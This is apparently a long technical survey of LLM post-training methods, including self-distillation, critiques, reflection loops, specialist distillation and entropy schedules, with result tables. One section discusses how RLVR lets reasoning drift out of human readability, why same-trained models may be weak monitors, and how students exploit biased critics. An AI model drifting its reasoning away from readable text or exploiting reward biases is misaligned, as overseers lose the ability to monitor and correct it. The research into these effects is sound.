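| Complete reasoning | +2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without any extra information. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of information tested. In SmolLM3-3B, complete reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 all the versions compared performed worse than the starting model.

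The gain without extra information probably arose because the teacher had thinking on while the student answered directly, as in OPSD. When the student also trained with thinking on, the gains turned into losses with all three kinds of information that Zhang and colleagues tried. These results agree with those from a similar test of OPSD by Adhinarta and colleagues.

He and colleagues found a stranger effect in OPSD, which caps how much each vocabulary entry can add to the loss. An entry above the cap no longer pulls the student towards the teacher, and the entries that reach the cap are those the teacher likes more than the student does. Suppose the student gives "wait" 60% and "so" 40%, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. Without a cap, the update lowers "wait" and raises "so". With a cap that "so" exceeds, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two logits are

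wait: 0.3 · 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.12

so: 0.3 · 0.4 = +0.12

where the factor 0.3 is the teacher's total probability for entries below the cap. Training moves against the derivative, so it raises "wait" and lowers "so", away from the teacher.

In their experiments, the student moved further from its teacher during capped training. Qwen3-8B's responses more than doubled in length, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its teacher, wrote shorter responses and got worse. Their cap was extremely low, at 0.0000001. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05, which still lets smaller disagreements move the student in the intended direction.

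He and colleagues then reversed the signal on purpose, training the student towards probabilities proportional to (student's probability)² / (teacher's probability). In the example, "wait" would rise from 60% to 84%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 62.9% when the teacher saw the right solutions and reached 71.5% when it saw solutions to unrelated problems. A weaker reversal with the right solutions reached 73.3%.

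The content of the solutions evidently mattered little here, and the model may not have learned any new mathematics. Wang and colleagues measured 76.3% accuracy for the untrained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, so the reversed signal may only have restored long reasoning that the model could already do. Under the stronger reversal, responses kept growing until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero by step 60.

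Such controls have also confirmed that feedback can matter, as in the RLTF and Feedback Descent experiments described earlier. Robert and Qader also recommend giving each method the same compute budget, testing on benchmarks released after the model's training data, and repeating the experiment with a model outside the Qwen family. Runs should also be long enough to show collapse, since some collapses appear only after several hundred steps.

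### Selecting tokens or reversing the signal

*STEPS* addresses this by limiting how much the teacher can change. An annotator, either another language model or the model being trained, marks the decisive steps in correct attempts or the errors in failed ones. The marked text covers at most a quarter of the response. The teacher sees only a general label such as "missed case", not a solution. Self-distillation is applied to the marked tokens at full strength for ten training steps, then gradually reduced until step 40. GRPO trains the remaining tokens from the start and gradually takes over the marked ones.

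On Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy by 2.8 points over GRPO, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.9. Keeping self-distillation at full strength throughout lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average from 60.2% to 54.9%, although this also kept GRPO from training on the marked tokens. Marking errors worked better than marking the same number of tokens at random, so the choice of tokens matters as well as their number.

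Kim, Jeon and colleagues keep GRPO and reverse the teacher's influence on correct attempts. Their method, RLRT, multiplies each token's advantage in a correct attempt by

(1 − λ) + λ · clip( student's probability / teacher's probability, 1 − c, 1 + c )

With λ = 0.5 and c = 1, a token with a probability of 30% under the student and 10% under the teacher has a ratio of 3, which the clip reduces to 2, giving a weight of 1.5. If the probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 0.67. The idea is that successful solutions the teacher would have been unlikely to produce are worth reinforcing. RLSD, described earlier, uses the inverse ratio, so it gives more weight to tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student. The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks.

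| Training method | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 35.2% | 55.4% |
| RLSD | 33.2% | 52.9% |
| RLRT | 39.4% | 65.5% |

Most uses of a teacher in earlier experiments reduced the benefit of extra attempts, but RLRT led GRPO by ten points in pass@16. On Qwen3-8B, which already had extensive training in reasoning, RLRT's lead in average accuracy was only 1.6 points. RLRT also doesn't help with sparse rewards, because it needs a correct attempt to reinforce. When the researchers applied the same weights to wrong attempts as well, responses grew without limit and training collapsed around step 40. The results with unrelated solutions raise the question of how much of RLRT's gain would remain if the teacher saw the wrong solution.

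### Wrong and exploitable critics

Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the annotator while training Qwen3-8B.

| Annotator | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.8% |
| The model in training | 80.7% |
| Strong commercial model | 81.5% |

Weaker annotators reduced the gain but did not push accuracy below GRPO's. The interval for the model in training runs from −0.3 to +3.8 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The test in *STEPS* also limits how much harm a weak annotator can do, because the annotator affects only a quarter of each response for 40 steps.

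A wrong answer in the teacher's prompt can do far more damage. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the reversed signal and answers that contradicted the student's own, average response length fell from 3,900 tokens to 3.3 by step 80. A conflicting answer makes the teacher assign a lower probability to ending the response, so a student trained to move away from the teacher learns to stop almost immediately. Robert and Qader report that a teacher given grading criteria written by people produced much better students than one given criteria written by a language model.

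These experiments involve mistaken or irrelevant information, not a critic with a consistent bias that the student learns to exploit. The process reward model and the praise for conciseness described earlier show how a student can exploit such a bias. How much a biased critique affects the student depends on the training method. RLTF checks the revised answer, so a critique that leads to a wrong answer earns no reward. SDPO has no such check between the feedback and the update, so a misleading comment changes the student's probabilities directly.

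### Can people still read the reasoning?

People who oversee a model may read its written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. A reward for the final answer doesn't require that reasoning to stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define *language drift* as

average over prompts of KL( human text ‖ model's text )

where the text includes both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR, because a model can change its reasoning in any way without losing reward if its answers stay equally good. Supervised fine-tuning does have a limit. It compares the whole text with a fixed set of examples, so the loss would rise if the model made ordinary language extremely unlikely. These results concern what each method permits, and a particular fine-tuned model could still drift further than a particular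 RLVR model.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that keeping reasoning readable may lower performance. The proof only partly supports this inference, because drift also includes changes in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that gives the wrong answer only 0.01% of the time has a drift of 0.6 nats, and the drift grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This can happen even if the reasoning stays in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people get wrong, the same reasoning followed by a right answer would no longer mean what it used to.

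The researchers trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. Three other small models then received part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted its answer. For Llama and Gemma, these predictions were less accurate after RLVR than after fine-tuning, even when the two trained versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

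The researchers attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas Llama started at 8% and Gemma at 3%. With only three models and one dataset, other differences between the model families could also explain the result. RLVR-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse than fine-tuned copies at following reasoning from other runs of the same model, so a model with the same training may be a poor monitor.

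Besides readability, overseers care about changes in properties such as safety and factuality. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning changed measures of these properties more than RLVR, which shifted them by an average of only 1.5 points.

Sullivan and Koller tested RLVR with a reward for the final answer, so their experiments don't show how critiques or self-distillation affect drift. A frozen self-teacher might limit drift because it gives the student a fixed target for every token of the reasoning. A teacher that updates along with the student could drift too. Overseers face a different problem if self-distillation removes words of doubt, because the reasoning may stay readable while giving fewer signs that the model is unsure.

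## Does splitting training into separate stages help?

Finding a better behaviour and storing it in a model's weights are different tasks, and they may need different training signals. A model can search for good answers using rewards, feedback or extra computing power, and a later stage can train it, or a smaller model, to give those answers directly. Training in stages makes sparse rewards easier to handle, but the evidence that it keeps outputs varied is much weaker. The developers of several very large models now rely on staged training.

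### Writing the lesson down first

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, described learning from a single final reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". Training reinforces even the wrong turns in a successful attempt, whereas a person would review the solution and work out which parts went well. Karpathy said that language models had no equivalent of this review.

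The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* describes Karpathy's proposal for "system prompt learning", in which the model keeps what it has learned as text in its prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, a coding agent that keeps breaking a project's tests might leave itself a note to run them before finishing. Karpathy compares the process to sleep, when the brain consolidates information. By that analogy, later training would move the note into the weights so the prompt wouldn't keep growing.

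*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) covers the writing half of this idea. A coding agent reads a fixed set of another agent's recorded attempts and writes a file of rules, which becomes the other agent's new prompt.

Karpathy also explained why the training half is hard. If a model reflects on the same chapter of a book ten times, each reflection looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. Training on too much of this text narrows the model further. Written lessons could therefore make up for sparse rewards but also speed up the loss of variety.

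### Reflecting between two attempts

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, combine both halves in one training loop, which they call ERL:

1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is too low, the model writes a reflection on how to do better. It can also read earlier reflections that led to success.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in its prompt.
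4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection, which earns the same reward as the second attempt.
5. Supervised training makes successful second attempts more likely when the prompt contains only the task.

Search and consolidation alternate throughout training instead of running as two long phases. The last step resembles RLTF's training on revised answers, except that the model writes its own reflections, so no stronger critic adds outside knowledge.

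Shi and colleagues tested ERL on Sokoban, FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole) and HotpotQA, where the model searches for facts and combines them to answer a question. In the two grid games, the model received no rules and had to discover what the symbols and actions did. It earned a reward of 1 for completing the game and 0 otherwise. HotpotQA gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. To keep the amount of computation similar, the GRPO baseline made ten attempts per task, while ERL made five first attempts and up to five second attempts. The table shows the average reward in the final evaluation.

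| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without stored reflections | ERL without reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

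The paper reports gains of up to 81% in multi-step environments and 11% in tool use. These percentages are absolute differences in reward, multiplied by 100. Qwen3-4B went from solving about 6% of Sokoban puzzles to 87%, and its HotpotQA score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.45 to 0.56. The Sokoban gain was unusually large, since half of the six gains were 0.11 or less.

In the version without reflection, the model saw its first attempt and a general instruction to improve. This version produced about two thirds of Qwen's gain on Sokoban, so much of that gain came simply from having a second attempt. But on FrozenLake, it did much worse than GRPO. Storing reflections made little difference in most cases and slightly lowered Olmo's performance on Sokoban, perhaps because mistaken early reflections stayed in memory.

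These ablations don't remove step 5, so they don't show how much the model gains from consolidating its improved answers. The results are also average rewards, which don't measure variety.

### Warm starts

The most common form of staging is a *warm start*, in which the model imitates example solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Jason Wei gives the usual reason in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*: imitation gets the model's success rate above zero, after which the model learns better from its own attempts than from more imitation, because its strengths differ from those of the people it imitates.

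A warm start can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs before it receives any reward, as in the Olmo 3 models and the heavily fine-tuned coding model described earlier. Developers therefore have to stop imitation training while the outputs are still varied enough for reinforcement learning to explore.

### Training specialists, then combining them

Mixed reinforcement learning trains one model on several skills at once, such as mathematics, programming and web search, but improving one skill may weaken another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi dealt with this problem in a model with 309 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and search. It then used these specialists as teachers for a single student model through on-policy distillation,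 matching each prompt to the teacher for its domain.

The student's advantage for each token combines the teacher's judgement with an ordinary reward:

A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability ) + α · A(reward)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 30% and the student gives it 10%, the first term is +1.10, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The student can therefore learn from a problem even when all its attempts fail.

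| Test | Student before distillation | Best teacher | Student after distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On ten of the report's twelve tests, the student scored above the best teacher or less than a point below it. The exceptions were web search, where it closed only a third of the gap to the best teacher, and creative writing, where the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation, so distillation lowered its score.

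*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each specialist model is fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO, and the final model learns from more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation. The report says this distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage used in the previous version.

DeepSeek's researchers also compute the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. Comparing teacher and student only at the token the student sampled requires less computation but gives a noisy estimate. In the earlier example, where the student's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the teacher's are 0.5 each, the true divergence is 0.64 nats, but the single-token estimate is +0.68 on 99% of draws and −3.91 on the rest. According to DeepSeek's report, such noise often makes training unstable.

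*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further models that combine specialists. Developers still disagree about the order of the stages. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers run mixed reinforcement learning before distillation. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as game development, the teacher models learn from written demonstrations instead of rewards.

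It is also unclear how much it helps to distill from the student's own attempts. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging the weights of several image-and-text specialists closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched distillation on the student's own attempts.

None of these designs removes the problem of sparse rewards. A specialist trained by reinforcement learning still has to find its first successes, and the student benefits only from what the specialist found.

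### Where to spend scarce problems

If reliable problems with checkable answers are in short supply, a developer has to choose which model should train on them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, argue for using sparse rewards on a larger model, which is more likely to find good solutions, and passing the result to a smaller one through token-level targets. Their workflow has four stages:

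1. GRPO trains the larger model, which becomes the teacher.
2. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher wrote, using the forward KL.
3. The student writes its own attempts and learns to match the teacher on those, using the reverse KL.
4. If any problems are left over, GRPO trains the student on them.

Stage 2 comes before stage 3 because the reverse KL has little effect on tokens that an untrained student almost never generates. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, Alibaba's researchers used a related order for the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025, training them first on text from stronger models.

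Sang and colleagues tested the workflow with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts, without stage 4.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO directly on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Without stage 1 (teacher not trained by GRPO) | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Without stage 2 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
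| Without stage 3 | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Training the teacher made the largest difference. With an untrained teacher, the student did worse than with direct GRPO, even though the teacher was nearly five times its size. The results ranked the same way for Llama-3.1-8B with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, where accuracy on mathematics was 55.4% with an untrained teacher, 59.8% with direct GRPO and 62.1% with a trained teacher. On two programming benchmarks, the staged method beat direct GRPO by 3.3 and 3.8 points.

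Holding back problems for stage 4, the final round of GRPO, brought no advantage. With half of the problems held back, stage 4 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.4% to 78.5%, while extra training on old problems reached only 75.7%, so the student had clearly become able to learn from sparse rewards. But using all the problems in the earlier stages gave 79.3%.

The comparison keeps the number of problems equal but not the amount of compute, and GRPO takes much more compute on an 8-billion-parameter model than on the student. The student also gains only part of the teacher's skill. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, scored 88.4% on MATH-500 after GRPO, so the staged method closed about a quarter of the gap between direct GRPO on the student and GRPO on the teacher.

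### What the student fails to inherit

A distilled student can nearly match its teacher on some tests and still do worse than the original model on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets, then distilled each into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on two easier benchmarks, but scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition problems.

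The teachers had lost even more on the competition problems, 11.4 points, so the distilled model did not inherit their full loss. Distillation also lost less than mixed reinforcement learning when the researchers combined several datasets, 11.2 points compared with 15.7. However, the researchers counted a benchmark as unfamiliar if any of the three specialist teachers scored 97% or less of the original model's result, which partly builds the teachers' losses into the comparison.

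Two other experiments depend less on that rule. In one, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the student on the competition problems, but the student still ended up 3.0 points below its starting level. In the other, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic and defined difficulty by the number of operations. The student gained 93 to 96% as much as its teacher on problems of the length used in distillation, but only 76 to 86% as much on longer ones. Combining a more capable teacher with broader training data eliminated the losses on the unfamiliar benchmarks, so staging does not necessarily cause them.

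### Does staging protect variety?

Combining specialists does not necessarily give a model more ways to solve a problem. If every mathematics prompt goes to the same teacher, the student learns that teacher's methods, which reinforcement learning may already have narrowed. The coding and search specialists cannot restore any mathematical methods that teacher has lost. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes distilling twelve specialists into one model, says that entropy "contracts without collapsing", but the student could still have lost some of its strategies.

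Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, tracked variety from one stage to the next more closely. The study trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on geometry problems with diagrams. One copy started with on-policy distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, and the other two started by imitating the same teacher's correct solutions under different settings. All three then trained with GRPO.

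| First stage | Entropy during GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@16 after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, about 0.07–0.11 late | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Imitation, tuned for geometry | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Imitation, tuned to keep other skills | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% |

Distillation gave the model several times as much entropy, and the difference lasted through GRPO. The distilled model's lead in pass@16 disappeared during GRPO, which raised the pass@16 of the two imitation models and slightly lowered that of the distilled one. Best validation accuracy was also nearly the same, at 53.1 to 53.8%. On MathVista, a separate benchmark, pass@16 differed by at most 1.2 points across all six models.

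The first stage therefore affected how random the model's tokens were for the rest of training, but not how many problems it could eventually solve. We cannot tell from Shen's experiment whether distillation itself caused the difference in entropy, because the distilled model trained on all 2,101 problems, while the imitation models trained on only the 807 that the teacher had solved. Shen also did not repeat the training runs with different random seeds.

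In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the entropy target partway through reinforcement learning. An entropy bonus encouraged varied outputs for the first 800 steps, then an entropy penalty made the model more certain over the last 200. Entropy rose to about four times its starting value, then fell to about a fifth of that peak. The main task was to locate the right element in a screenshot, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

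| Entropy schedule | Half of the labels wrong | All labels correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Raise throughout | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Lower throughout | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Lower, then raise | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| Raise, then lower | 80.2% | 83.6% |

The order mattered, as we would expect if early variety keeps the model from settling on wrong labels and gives GRPO more mixed groups. This result also fits the Entrocraft experiments, in which the best schedule gradually lowered entropy. With 500 test examples, though, differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The schedule also did not help in every setting. It performed about as well as plain GRPO at identifying pet breeds. On screenshots with half the labels wrong, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 61.2% to 69.8% but lowered that of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B from 32.8% to 25.2%.

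This schedule uses variety to find a better answer, then deliberately reduces it. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results support exploring before reducing variety, but they don't show that the finished model can still produce different solutions. This experiment and Shen's both used vision-language models on small datasets, and the effects may differ in text-only models that reason over thousands of tokens.
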